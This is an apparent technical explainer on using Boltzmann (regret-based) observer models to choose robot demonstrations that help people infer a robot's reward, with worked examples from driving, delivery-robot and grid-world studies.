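# Boltzmann observer models for choosing examples that teach a robot's reward

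## Teaching people a robot's reward by showing them its behavior

A robot that plans its own movements usually does so by maximizing a reward, a numerical score for how well a course of action serves its task. People who ride in the robot or work beside it can predict it better if they know roughly what the reward favors. Narayan (2025) recounts in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* that earlier researchers tried giving people the numbers directly, but the numbers overwhelmed them once the task became complex. The alternative is to show people examples of the robot's behavior and let them work out the reward for themselves. Which examples will help depends on how people learn from them, so the robot needs a model of the people watching. One candidate is the Boltzmann observer model, in which the worse the robot's behavior would be if a possible reward were the true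 one, the more the observer doubts that reward. A single parameter sets how sharply the doubt grows.

*Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard illustration. A self-driving car has to move into the right-hand lane. If the lane is empty, an aggressive car and a defensive car move over in the same way, and a passenger learns nothing about how the car trades safety against speed. If another car is driving in that lane, the aggressive car speeds up and cuts in front, while the defensive car brakes and merges behind, so the passenger can learn about that tradeoff from a single merge.

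Passengers would eventually learn to anticipate a self-driving car just by riding in it, but *Optimizing for Robot Transparency* (Huang, 2019) suggests that this might take hours or even days, during which they would rely on a machine they misjudge. Nobody can list every traffic situation in advance, the way engineers can list everything a factory robot will do. Huang therefore proposes a short training phase, in a simulator if the revealing situations are hard to stage on a real road. Passengers don't have to write down the reward or put a number on a maneuver. They only need to understand the car's trade-offs well enough to anticipate what it will do in situations they have not seen. Showing people a robot's behavior also helps when the robot learned its reward from them. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian and Alvarez Valdivia, 2023) concludes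 that people can teach a robot better, and trust it more, when it conveys back to them what it has learned.

### Environments, trajectories and rewards

An environment is a specific situation in which the robot has to act. In Huang and colleagues' driving simulator, each environment fixes the lanes, the car's starting state and goal, and the movements of one other car. Varying these gave 21,216 environments. A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of the robot's states and actions. An example consists of an environment and the robot's trajectory in it.

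Features are the measurable quantities that matter for the task. The driving simulator has five: closeness to the other car, acceleration, deviation from the initial speed, turning, and distance from the goal. The reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features, added up over time:

R(ξ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + θ₂φ₂(ξ) + … + θₖφₖ(ξ)

Here φ₁ to φₖ are the feature totals and θ is the list of weights. Driving styles differ only in θ. In the driving study, the true weights, θ*, were −64, −0.1, −1, −0.1 and −0.5, all negative because each feature measures something undesirable. The closeness feature has its own scale, so its weight of −64 does not imply extreme caution, and Huang and colleagues describe the resulting car as not overly cautious about other cars. A weighted sum can still express complicated rewards, because each feature can be as complicated a function of the situation as the designer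 likes.

In a given environment, the optimal trajectory for θ is the one with the highest reward under θ. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by a Carnegie Mellon University team, uses a delivery robot that earns 26 points for delivering a package and loses 3 points for entering mud and 1 point for every action. Suppose a mud patch lies on the direct route and going around it takes two extra actions. The robot would lose 2 points by going around and 3 by entering the mud, so it goes around. If the detour took four extra actions, the robot would drive through the mud, even though its reward hadn't changed.

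### The person as the learner

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the goal of inverse reinforcement learning as recovering a reward function from a set of expert demonstrations. The expert is usually a person and the learner a machine, but here the robot demonstrates and a person, called the observer, infers the robot's reward.

The inference never has a unique answer. Someone who sees the delivery robot take its two-action detour can conclude that the penalty for mud is at least 2 points, but 3, 5 and 50 fit equally well. Doubling every weight would not change any decision either. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) therefore have the teacher aim for the learner to end up with some reward whose optimal behavior scores as well as the teacher's own, even if its weights differ. That is enough for a passenger, because rewards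 that always lead to the same behavior also lead to the same predictions.

Limited evidence suggests that people do reason this way. Narayan asked 25 participants to explain their predictions of a simulated robot's moves. Fifteen of them reasoned mostly in terms of costs and trade-offs, and they predicted the robot better than most of the others, who used approaches such as restating the goal or copying earlier examples. This reasoning may improve predictions, or people who are good at the task may just happen to reason this way. In the Carnegie Mellon study, participants also commented more often on rewards than on memorizing moves, but they had learned in the tutorial that a weighting of features determined the score, which may have prompted those comments.

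Researchers formalize this reasoning by assigning a probability to each candidate reward, meaning each θ the observer thinks the robot might have. The probabilities before an example form the prior. The likelihood is how probable the observer would find the shown trajectory if a given candidate were true. Multiplying each candidate's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescaling so the results sum to 1, gives the posterior, which represents the observer's opinion after the example.

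Suppose a passenger considers just two candidate rewards, "aggressive" and "defensive", and gives each a prior of 0.5. The car merges into an empty lane, which is equally likely under both candidates, so the posterior stays at 0.5 for each. Next the car cuts in front of another vehicle. The passenger expects this from an aggressive car with probability 0.8 and from a defensive one with probability 0.1. The products are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and dividing each by their sum, 0.45, gives 0.89 for "aggressive" and 0.11 for "defensive". A second example with the same probabilities would raise "aggressive" to about 0.98. A passenger who started with a prior of only 0.2 for "aggressive" would reach 0.67 after the first cut-in, rather than 0.89.

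### The teaching problem

The robot knows θ* and wants the observer to believe in it. Huang and colleagues state the task as a search over environments: find E₁, …, Eₙ that maximize

P(θ* | ξ₁, …, ξₙ)

where ξᵢ is the robot's optimal trajectory in environment Eᵢ. The quantity is the observer's posterior on the true reward after all n examples. The robot has no freedom in how it behaves, since it always takes the trajectory that is best under θ*. It can only choose where to be seen. Huang derives the same objective from a measure of distance between beliefs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence from complete certainty in θ* to the observer's present belief equals −log P(θ*), so raising the posterior on θ* and closing the gap in understanding are one and the same thing.

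A grid world from Huang's thesis shows how much the robot's starting position can affect what an observer learns. The robot earns 10 points on a dark blue square and 1 on a light blue square, and loses 10 on grey squares. The observer does not know which blue square is worth more or whether grey squares carry a penalty, so there are four candidate reward functions. If the robot starts beside the dark blue square, it steps onto it, and the observer learns nothing about grey squares. If it starts beside the light blue square, it passes up that square and walks around the grey squares to the dark blue one, which shows the observer that dark blue is worth more and that grey squares carry a penalty.

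The formulation assumes that the observer already knows which features matter and counts θ* among the candidates. If a passenger has never considered that the car's reward might depend on smooth acceleration, reweighting the other candidates cannot lead them to believe it.

The problem belongs to machine teaching, in which a teacher who already knows the answer designs data so that a learner will find it. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, give the example of a geologist who can tell rock types apart but cannot transfer that ability directly into a student's head, and so has to pick good specimens. They also show how much choosing the examples can reduce the number needed. To locate a threshold between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, a learner needs on the order of 1,000 randomly drawn points, each labeled as below or above the threshold. A learner that chooses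 which points to have labeled needs around 10, because it can halve the interval each time. A teacher who knows the threshold needs to provide only two points, one just below it and one just above.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, introduced one of the field's basic measures, the teaching dimension, which is the number of well-chosen examples that suffices to single out any concept in a class. Ayumi Shinohara and Satoru Miyano independently developed a similar framework. To prevent the teacher and learner from agreeing on a secret code, Goldman and Kearns required the examples to work for every learner whose hypothesis fits all the data. The teacher must therefore rule out every wrong concept, which makes finding the shortest lesson a set-cover problem. Each example covers the wrong concepts it contradicts, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that cover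 them all.

A teacher who relies on a specific model of the learner can fail badly if the model is wrong. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that fits a straight line through the origin. One point on the line is enough to teach it to a learner that uses ordinary least squares. If the learner instead uses ridge regression, which pulls its estimates toward zero, the teacher has to place the point off the line to compensate. A robot's success in teaching people therefore depends heavily on the likelihood it attributes to the observer.

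### The exact-inference observer

Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, extended machine teaching from classification to tasks that unfold over many steps. Their learner uses inverse reinforcement learning and takes each demonstrated action to be at least as good as every alternative. If the robot does a in some state where it could have done b, the learner concludes that

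θ · (μₐ − μ_b) ≥ 0

where μₐ and μ_b are the feature totals to expect after each action. Every such inequality slices the space of possible weights in two and throws one side away. "Mud costs at least 2" is an inequality of this kind. Cakmak and Lopes had their program pick, one after another, the demonstrations that left the smallest volume of weights standing. It favored starting points where two routes were nearly balanced, such as the spot from which a long way around over cheap ground only just beats a short way over costly ground. Learners who saw demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many to do equally well in two of the tasks, and about 8 times as many in the other two.

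Brown and Niekum found that the volume of the surviving set can drop to zero while infinitely many candidates remain. This happens when a robot demonstrates two equally good actions from the same state, because the inequalities then force an exact equality and the set becomes flat. Their method lists the inequalities that define all rewards under which the robot's policy (its choice of action in every state) is optimal, and adds examples until these inequalities are covered. On 20 random grid worlds, it showed the learner 17 state-action pairs on average, and the learner then chose the wrong action in 0.7 percent of states. The volume method stopped after 5 to 8 pairs, and the learner chose the wrong action in 19 to 31 percent of states.

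Both methods assume the same learner, an exact-inference observer. Its likelihood for a shown trajectory is 1 if the trajectory is optimal under a candidate reward and 0 otherwise. A candidate is therefore ruled out permanently once it has likelihood 0, and with a uniform prior, the remaining candidates are equally probable.

Exact inference is a fine description of a computer program, but it is hard to believe as a description of a person. In the example of the delivery robot and its two-action detour, suppose a candidate reward makes mud cost 1.9 points. Driving through would then have been better by a tenth of a point, so the exact-inference observer rules this candidate out as firmly as one under which mud costs nothing. Few people could tell by watching the robot that 1.9 is too low. Huang and colleagues point out that people do not perceive a robot's exact trajectory or the exact state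 of its surroundings, and cannot necessarily tell a perfect trajectory from one that is very slightly worse. In one environment in their driving simulator, every wrong candidate called for a trajectory at least slightly different from the best one under the true reward. A single example therefore eliminated them all, and a robot that relied on the exact-inference model would have shown its passenger one maneuver and stopped.

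The Carnegie Mellon team tested examples designed for an exact learner on people. They gave 54 participants either the most informative examples by Brown and Niekum's method or the same number of less informative ones, then asked them to predict the robot's path in new environments. Participants who had seen the most informative examples predicted optimally 61 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for medium and 67 percent for low information. The differences were not statistically significant, so the study does not show that informative examples do harm, and participants had little to learn from, with only two or three examples per task. Still, the most informative examples did not clearly improve participants' predictions, as they should have for an exact-inference observer. Participants also tended to rate the most informative examples as the least informative.

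The obvious fix is to let an example make a candidate reward less credible without ruling it out. Under a soft likelihood, the observer judges each candidate by how much reward the robot would have given up by taking the shown trajectory if that candidate were true. If the robot would have given up a tenth of a point, the candidate stays nearly as credible as before. If it would have given up much more, the candidate becomes very hard to believe, though never impossible.

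## How the observer's belief changes after each example

To apply the soft likelihood, the observer has to put a number on what the robot would have given up. That number is the regret. For a trajectory ξ that the robot shows in some environment, the regret under a candidate reward θ is

d(θ) = max R(ξ′; θ) − R(ξ; θ)

where the maximum runs over every trajectory ξ′ the robot could have taken there. Both terms use the candidate's weights, whatever the true ones are. Regret is never negative, because ξ is itself one of the trajectories in the maximum. The observer multiplies the old belief in each candidate by the weight

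exp(−λ d(θ))

and rescales the results to sum to 1. The rationality parameter λ is a positive number that sets how fast the weight falls as regret grows.

### One update, step by step

In the delivery robot example, the direct route crosses mud and the detour takes two extra actions, each losing 1 point. The true penalty for mud is 3 points. Suppose the observer considers penalties of 0, 1.9, 3 and 6, gives each a prior of 0.25, and has λ = 1. The robot takes the detour.

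The observer now works out the robot's best route under each candidate penalty. With a penalty of 0, the best route was straight through the mud, so the detour wasted 2 points. With a penalty of 1.9, the detour wasted 0.1 points. With a penalty of 3 or 6, the detour was the best route, so the regret is zero. The weights are therefore 0.14, 0.90, 1 and 1, and after rescaling the beliefs are 0.04, 0.30, 0.33 and 0.33.

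In a second environment the detour takes four extra actions, and the robot drives through the mud. Driving through is the best choice under the three lower penalties. Under a penalty of 6 it loses 2 points compared with the detour, so that candidate gets a weight of 0.14. The beliefs, from the lowest penalty to the highest, become 0.06, 0.42, 0.46 and 0.06. An exact-inference observer would now be certain that the penalty is 3. The Boltzmann observer has nearly ruled out the lowest and highest penalties but still assigns almost as much belief to 1.9 as to 3.

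The robot always acts optimally under θ*, so the true reward has zero regret in every example. The odds after n examples are then

P(θ*) / P(θ) = (prior odds) × exp(λ [d₁(θ) + … + dₙ(θ)])

The examples affect the observer's belief only through their total regret, so their order makes no difference, and ten examples with a regret of 0.1 each change the belief as much as one example with a regret of 1. Belief in θ* can't fall, because its weight is always 1 and no other candidate's weight is higher.

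### Where the formula comes from

The exponential came into this work from research on the opposite problem, in which a machine infers a person's reward. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) argued that a machine should keep a probability distribution over rewards, since an expert's behavior is rarely enough to identify a single one. Their likelihood describes an expert who usually chooses well but can err. It makes the probability of an action a in state s proportional to exp(αQ*(s, a)), where Q* is the expected total reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and α expresses confidence in the expert. They noted the resemblance to the Boltzmann distribution in physics, in which a state's probability falls exponentially with its energy. In that analogy, 1/α is the temperature.

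A year later Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reached an exponential over whole trajectories by another route. They asked which probability distribution over paths reproduces the expert's average feature totals. Many distributions do, so they took the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that expresses no preference among paths beyond what the feature totals require. It has the form

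P(ξ | θ) = exp(R(ξ; θ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) sums the numerator over all possible paths. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and better paths are exponentially more probable. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* points out, this simple form holds only in deterministic environments, where the current state and action fully determine the next state. Elsewhere the formula also has to include the probabilities of chance events.

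Regret appears once λ multiplies the reward and both the numerator and the denominator are divided by exp(λ × the best reward attainable under θ). The result is the normalized likelihood:

P(ξ | θ) = exp(−λ d(θ)) / K(θ)

Here K(θ) is the sum of exp(−λ × regret) over all trajectories in the environment. The soft likelihood is the numerator alone.

Psychologists developed a similar model of people who watch others act. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that observers know roughly how a rational agent would plan for each possible goal, and use Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the agent's actions. In their model, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of β times that action's expected value. In one experiment, 16 participants watched an animated "alien" move through simple mazes with three marked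 goals, and rated how likely each goal was when the animation paused partway.

In some mazes, the alien walked around a wall on a route that was efficient for both goal A and goal B, and participants rated the two goals about equally likely. When the same wall had a gap that offered a shortcut to B, participants rated B much less likely while the alien was still walking around the wall. An alien heading for B would have used the gap. Participants evidently compared the path they saw with the best path for each goal, as regret does. However, the mazes tested inferences about destinations, whereas Huang wants passengers to infer trade-offs, which can differ between two cars going to the same place.

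### What the rationality parameter could describe

The same weight, exp(−λ × regret), fits at least three accounts of what goes on in the observer.

One interpretation of the Boltzmann model is that the observer expects the robot to act noisily. The observer then expects small mistakes more often than large ones, so a trajectory with a little regret under a candidate reward is only weak evidence against that reward. λ then describes how noisily the robot acts, or at least how noisily the observer thinks it acts. Baker and colleagues use β this way, as the agent's level of determinism.

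Huang and colleagues attribute the imprecision to the observer. Their robot acts perfectly, and the observer may know this, but has difficulty comparing the total rewards of two trajectories. Huang and colleagues adopt the exponential form without deriving it from a theory of perception, but a simple model can produce it. In this model, the observer overlooks any shortfall below some tolerance, which varies randomly between viewings and follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. A candidate with regret d then survives a viewing with probability exp(−λd). With λ = 2, the average tolerance is half a point.

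The remaining explanation is that the observer judges the evidence correctly but updates too little. If a full update multiplies belief by exp(−regret), an observer who gives the evidence 30 percent of its full weight multiplies belief by exp(−0.3 × regret), which is the soft likelihood with λ = 0.3.

Because the updates are identical, observing how someone's belief in the candidates changes cannot by itself show which account is right, but the accounts differ in their other predictions. Someone who thinks the robot is noisy should expect occasional mistakes in new situations, and should update more sharply after hearing that it never errs. Someone who can't judge rewards finely should benefit from a slower replay or a display of the running score. Neither should make much difference to someone who is simply reluctant to change their mind. The partial-update account also gives the same formula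 only when K(θ) is left out. Raising a normalized likelihood to the power λ raises its denominator to that power too, and the result generally differs from the denominator for a noisy robot.

### What normalization changes

With the normalized likelihood, an example multiplies the odds of θ* against θ by

exp(λ d(θ)) × K(θ) / K(θ*)

The soft likelihood drops the second factor, so it is not strictly a probability distribution over trajectories. This affects the belief update because Bayes' rule compares rewards for a fixed trajectory, and K does not cancel when it differs from one reward to another. Huang and colleagues call their model equivalent to the maximum-entropy distribution because the two are proportional, but that holds only for a fixed reward as the trajectory varies.

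A reward whose weights are all zero shows the difference most clearly. Every trajectory is optimal under it, as Ziebart and colleagues note, so its regret is always zero. Under the soft likelihood, the zero reward therefore never becomes less credible relative to θ*, however many examples the observer sees. Under the normalized likelihood it does, because a robot indifferent to everything would have been just as likely to do something else. Suppose the delivery robot has only two routes, the two-action detour and the mud. Under the zero reward, K is 2. Under θ*, the muddy route has a regret of 1, so with λ = 1, K is 1 + exp(−1), or 1.37. One detour therefore raises the odds against indifference to 2/1.37, or 1.46 to 1, and ten such examples raise them to about 45 to 1. With a hundred routes, all but one of which have very high regret under θ*, a single example would raise the odds to nearly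 100 to 1.

Rewards close to zero are partly protected in the same way. Dividing all of a wrong candidate's reward weights by ten leaves its preferred behavior unchanged but also divides its regret by ten. An example that cuts the original candidate's weight in the observer's belief to 0.05 cuts the scaled-down copy's only to 0.74. An exact-inference observer could never tell the two rewards apart, but their weights are quite different under the soft likelihood, so the designer has to choose a scale for the candidates.

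Normalization can also move the observer's belief away from the true reward. In the two-route environment, a mud penalty of 6 makes the detour optimal just as the true penalty of 3 does, so the soft likelihood is the same for both. But a somewhat noisy robot would take the detour more reliably with a penalty of 6, because the muddy route would then be 4 points worse instead of 1. If these are the only two candidates and start equally likely, the normalized observer's belief in the true penalty falls from 0.50 to 0.43, even though the robot behaved perfectly.

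Using regret instead of the raw reward partly serves the purpose of a normalizer. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes the normalizing constant as a calibration that stops the inference from preferring rewards that merely raise the score of every trajectory. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, give an example of the error that can occur without one. A person shows a robot arm at what angle to hold a cup, and the robot weighs two candidate rewards, "horizontal" and "vertical". The horizontal reward gives lower scores throughout. A perfectly horizontal cup earns −5 under the horizontal reward and about −1.57 under the vertical one, so a robot that compares raw scores concludes that the person wants the cup vertical. Regret corrects this mistake because it measures how far a score falls below the best attainable under the same candidate.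 The horizontal cup has zero regret under "horizontal" and a regret of about 1.57 under "vertical".

Hoegerman and Losey treat this subtraction as one of three shortcuts for a sum that is usually impossible to compute. They call it the maximum approach because it replaces the sum over all trajectories with its largest term. This approach is algebraically the same as the soft likelihood. They prove that its error vanishes as the rationality parameter grows, provided each candidate has a single best trajectory. The error never vanishes for the zero reward, which fails that condition. In the cup example, estimating the sum from randomly sampled trajectories was more accurate than the maximum approach at low values of the parameter. In three simulated tasks, with 100 simulated people each, ignoring the sum gave the least accurate estimates.

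Those results concern machines that learn from noisy people, where the normalized likelihood is correct by construction. A model of a human observer should instead match how people update their beliefs, and a passenger may not weigh up every maneuver the car could have made. The soft likelihood only requires the passenger to imagine the best one. Huang and colleagues left out the normalization, saying in a footnote that including it gave very similar results. Their 1,000 candidate rewards were sampled uniformly at random, so probably none were close to the zero reward. The omission may matter more for someone who lists candidates by hand and includes the zero reward, under which the robot doesn't care about any of the features.

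### Whole trajectories or single actions

Ramachandran and Amir score a demonstration one action at a time, while Ziebart and colleagues score the whole trajectory. Both forms are still used. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the action-by-action likelihood the standard Boltzmann rationality model, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the whole-trajectory likelihood.

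Ziebart and colleagues explain the difference between whole-trajectory and action-by-action likelihoods with a small road map. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. At A, the driver can take a road straight to B or a road that later forks in two. The whole-trajectory likelihood gives each route a probability of one third. The action-by-action likelihood gives each road at A a probability of one half, and then each branch of the fork a probability of one half, so the direct route gets 50 percent and the forked routes get 25 percent each. These action-by-action probabilities also change if the driver makes the return trip from B to A.

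This is the label bias, a preference for trajectories that pass few choice points. *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020) and Huang both give it as a reason to prefer distributions over whole trajectories. The bias would distort what an observer learns. Suppose a passenger wonders whether a car is indifferent among the three routes or certain to take the one it has just taken. Under the whole-trajectory likelihood, the trip favors "certain" by 3 to 1 whichever route the car took. Under the action likelihood, the trip favors "certain" by 2 to 1 if the car took the direct route and by 4 to 1 if it took a forked one.

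The label bias comes entirely from the denominators. An action's shortfall is the best reward attainable from the present state minus the best attainable after taking that action. In a deterministic environment without discounting, as in Huang's driving experiments, the shortfalls along a trajectory add up to its regret. If the robot makes a wrong turn with a shortfall of 2 points and later another with a shortfall of 1, the trajectory's regret is 3. The action and trajectory likelihoods therefore have the same numerator, exp(−λ × regret). The action likelihood divides it by a separate sum at every state the robot passes through, while the trajectory likelihood divides it by a single sum over all trajectories. The soft likelihood divides by neither, so it has no label bias.

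The trajectory model predicted real behavior slightly but consistently better than the action model. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles, and fitted each model's road preferences to a fifth of the usable trips. On the other 7,403 trips, the trajectory model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8 percent of the distance, against 77.3 percent for the action model. The study tested how drivers choose routes, so it provides little evidence about how an observer interprets those choices. An action model more naturally describes an observer who forms an opinion before the trajectory is finished, as Baker and colleagues' participants did.

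### The grid world in numbers

Huang's grid world has only four candidate reward functions, few enough to follow each one. Huang writes each as a list of the rewards for the dark blue, light blue and grey squares, and the true one is θ* = [10, 1, −10]. Reaching either blue square ends the episode, and a discount factor of 0.9 reduces a reward by a tenth for each step of delay.

Suppose the robot starts one step from the light blue square. The dark blue square is seven steps away around the grey squares, or three steps away across two of them. The robot takes the seven-step route, which earns 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.31. In a second layout, the robot starts one step from the dark blue square and steps onto it. The light blue square is seven steps away around the grey squares, or five steps away across them. The regrets and resulting beliefs below assume λ = 1 and equal priors.

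| Candidate [dark blue, light blue, grey] | Regret, starting beside light blue | Belief afterwards | Regret, starting beside dark blue | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [10, 1, −10] (true) | 0 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.496 |
| [10, 1, 0] | 2.79 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.496 |
| [1, 10, −10] | 9.47 | below 0.001 | 4.31 | 0.007 |
| [1, 10, 0] | 9.47 | below 0.001 | 5.56 | 0.002 |

Both starting points show the observer which blue square the robot prefers, but only the long walk reveals the penalty on grey squares. The walk never touches a grey square, so it earns 5.31 under both [10, 1, −10] and [10, 1, 0], and the observer cannot infer the penalty from that reward alone. The observer infers it by comparing the walk with the shortcut, which would have earned 8.1 if grey squares carried no penalty. Without discounting, the walk and a penalty-free shortcut would both earn 10, and the observer would learn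 nothing about grey squares from the robot's detour.

Normalizing would hardly change the result. If the long route, the shortcut and the light blue square were the robot's only options, the odds of θ* against [10, 1, 0] would rise from 16.2 to 17.0. The gaps between trajectories are large compared with 1/λ, so each K is close to 1.

Huang calls the observer in this grid world an "exact-inference model", which can confuse readers because the likelihood is exponential and no candidate's probability ever reaches zero. The label refers to the person, who perceives the trajectory exactly, computes its reward exactly and makes "complete inference updates". This rules out imprecise judgment and partial updating, two of the three explanations for the exponential, and leaves only the third, that the person allows for a noisy robot. Later in the same thesis, "exact-inference" means an observer who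 gives every suboptimal trajectory a likelihood of zero, and who would therefore be certain of θ* after the long walk.

### What the update takes for granted

The observer must know the features and be able to compute the best trajectory under every candidate reward. The set of candidates is fixed, and if it lacks the true reward, the observer can't tell from the soft likelihood, because rescaling erases the overall size of the weights. With λ = 1, two candidates with regrets of 10 and 15 both explain the robot's behavior poorly, yet the observer favors the better one by 148 to 1. An exact-inference observer would eliminate every candidate, which would reveal the problem.

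Multiplying the weights from successive examples assumes that the examples are independent once the reward is known. Huang and colleagues justify this by noting that θ contains everything needed to compute a trajectory's probability. Showing the same merge twice therefore counts as twice the evidence, which is doubtful if the observer misses the same small difference both times. People's teaching doesn't fit the assumption well either. When ten participants corrected a robot arm by hand, Hoegerman and Losey recovered the intended reward more accurately by modeling each correction as dependent on the one before.

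Finally, the model assumes that the reward stays the same throughout, so the first example counts as much as the latest. Baker and colleagues tested a model with one fixed goal against others, and the one that best explained participants' ratings allowed the goal to change along the way. A fixed-goal model can explain a sudden turn only as noise, whereas participants quickly concluded that the alien they were watching was now heading somewhere else. Similarly, a passenger who sees a car brake behind one vehicle and cut in front of the next might decide that its driving style has changed, even though a single reward explains both maneuvers.

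## How examples are chosen, and why large margins are favored

The belief update is a formula, so a robot can calculate, before showing an example, what an observer would believe after seeing it. Huang therefore chooses examples by greedy selection. The program picks one example at a time, always the one that would most raise the observer's belief in the true reward θ*, and never revises an earlier pick. Comparing every possible set of ten examples would be infeasible, since the 21,216 environments in the driving simulator allow about 5 × 10³⁶ such sets.

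### The selection algorithm

The program starts from a list of environments, the true reward, a set of candidate rewards, a prior over them and a maximum number of examples. Huang samples 1,000 candidates uniformly at random because the sum over every possible reward in Bayes' rule cannot be computed exactly.

Before any selection, the program finds the optimal trajectory for every candidate in every environment, and the regret of the robot's own trajectory under that candidate. For the driving simulator this makes a table of about 21 million regrets. Each round of selection then has three steps:

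1. For every environment, update the observer's current beliefs as if the robot had shown its trajectory there.
2. Pick the environment that gives the highest belief in θ*.
3. Add it to the lesson, and start the next round from the beliefs it produces.

The program stops after ten examples, or sooner if no example would raise the belief in θ*. With the regrets already in the table, choosing a sequence took less than a minute, including the search for a value of λ.

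In 14,144 of the environments, two thirds of the total, the car reaches its goal without having to deal with the other car. Nobody has to mark these environments as uninformative, because when the candidates lead to nearly the same trajectory, the regrets are small, which makes the program less likely to choose that environment.

The algorithm doesn't remove an environment after picking it, so it can pick the same example again. The early stop matters less for a Boltzmann observer than for an exact-inference observer, which may have no wrong candidates left after one example. A Boltzmann observer's belief in θ* keeps rising as long as some environment has positive regret under some wrong candidate. Even so, the longest lesson in Huang's study had eight environments. The program may have picked some environments twice, or the later gains may have been too small to detect.

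### How margins add up

The regret of a shown trajectory under a wrong candidate is the example's margin against that candidate. A large margin means that the robot would have made a costly mistake if the candidate were true. Huang leaves the observer's belief as a product of likelihoods, but with a uniform prior and the soft likelihood it can be rearranged into a more revealing form. Let D(θ) be the sum of the margins of all examples shown so far against the wrong candidate θ. That candidate's weight has fallen from 1 to exp(−λD(θ)), while the weight of θ* is still 1. Dividing by the total gives

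P(θ*) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−λD(θ)))

where the sum runs over the wrong candidates. If the prior is not uniform, each term in the sum is multiplied by the candidate's prior probability divided by that of θ*.

The robot can raise P(θ*) only by shrinking the sum, and large margins shrink it fastest. With λ = 1, a margin of 0.1 leaves a candidate with 90 percent of its weight, a margin of 1 leaves 37 percent, and a margin of 2 leaves 14 percent. The best next example therefore has large margins against the candidates that still have most of their weight.

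Very large margins bring little extra benefit. A margin of 5 already removes more than 99 percent of a candidate's weight, so raising it to 50 removes less than another 1 percent. It is therefore better to spread a given total margin over several candidates. If there are two wrong candidates, an example with a margin of 1 against each raises the belief in θ* from 0.333 to 0.576. An example with a margin of 2 against one and 0 against the other raises it only to 0.468.

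A candidate also keeps its full weight if every example has zero margin against it, no matter how many examples the robot gives. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a related limit for exact learners. Even unlimited feedback in one environment can fail to rule out a wrong reward if a second environment involves trade-offs that never arise in the first. The robot then has to change the environment.

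### A worked case

Take the delivery robot again, which loses 3 points for mud and 1 point for each action. Suppose the observer considers the true reward and two wrong candidates. Under candidate A, mud costs nothing. Under candidate B, it costs 5.5 points. The robot can choose among three environments:

- In E1, the robot can move freely instead of in whole steps, and it cuts across the edge of a large patch of mud. A slightly shorter line would have crossed a little more mud, and a slightly longer line a little less. The shorter line would have been better by 0.1 points under A, and the longer line by 0.1 points under B.
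- In E2, the robot makes a detour of two extra actions around the mud. This wastes 2 points under A and is the right choice under B.
- In E3, the detour would take four extra actions, so the robot drives through the mud. This is right under A and loses 1.5 points under B.

The observer starts with a belief of 0.333 in each candidate, and λ is 1.

| Environment | Margin against A | Margin against B | Boltzmann observer's belief in θ* after this example alone | Exact-inference observer's belief in θ* |
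|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.356 | 1 |
| E2 | 2 | 0 | 0.468 | 0.5 |
| E3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.450 | 0.5 |

The exact-inference observer needs only E1, because the robot's line there is slightly suboptimal under both wrong candidates, A and B. For the Boltzmann observer, E1 is the worst of the three choices, although a large enough λ would reverse that. Greedy selection starts with E2, which removes most of A's weight but none of B's. It then adds E3, which raises the belief in θ* to 0.736, whereas adding E1 would have raised it only to 0.493.

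Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, arrive at the same order of examples for the same kind of delivery robot. After seeing the two-action detour, a person may well expect the robot to make a four-action detour too, so the robot next shows that it would drive through instead. They look for demonstrations that differ from what the learner would predict after the earlier ones. This criterion often agrees with the Boltzmann model's, because an example has a positive margin against a candidate reward only when another behavior would score higher under that candidate than what the robot does.

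### Higher stakes, same trade-off

The size of a margin depends on how much reward is at stake as well as on the trade-off. Suppose the direct route crosses two patches of mud and the detour takes four extra actions. The robot still accepts two extra actions for each patch it avoids, and an exact-inference observer again learns that the penalty for mud is at least 2 points. But the Boltzmann observer's margins all double. The margin against A is now 4, so A's weight falls to 0.02 instead of 0.14.

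The selection method of Larian and colleagues ignores the size of margins. It treats each example as a set of inequalities on the reward weights, counts inequalities that point in the same direction only once, and greedily picks the environments that add the most new ones. The two-patch detour would add nothing to the one-patch detour, and neither would a second showing of either. Larian and colleagues tested the method on simulated learners in sets of 50 small grid worlds, holding out ten from each set for testing. When they taught by demonstration, the method used 4.3 environments on average, and the learners then behaved optimally in the held-out worlds, while learners given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did not. Ignoring the size of margins evidently does little harm when the learner is a program that can check every inequality exactly.

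People might respond to higher stakes because a longer detour is easier to notice, a reason the Boltzmann model leaves out. But someone who thinks in ratios could see the two-patch detour as the same decision on a larger scale and learn nothing new from it.

### Whether people add up evidence this way

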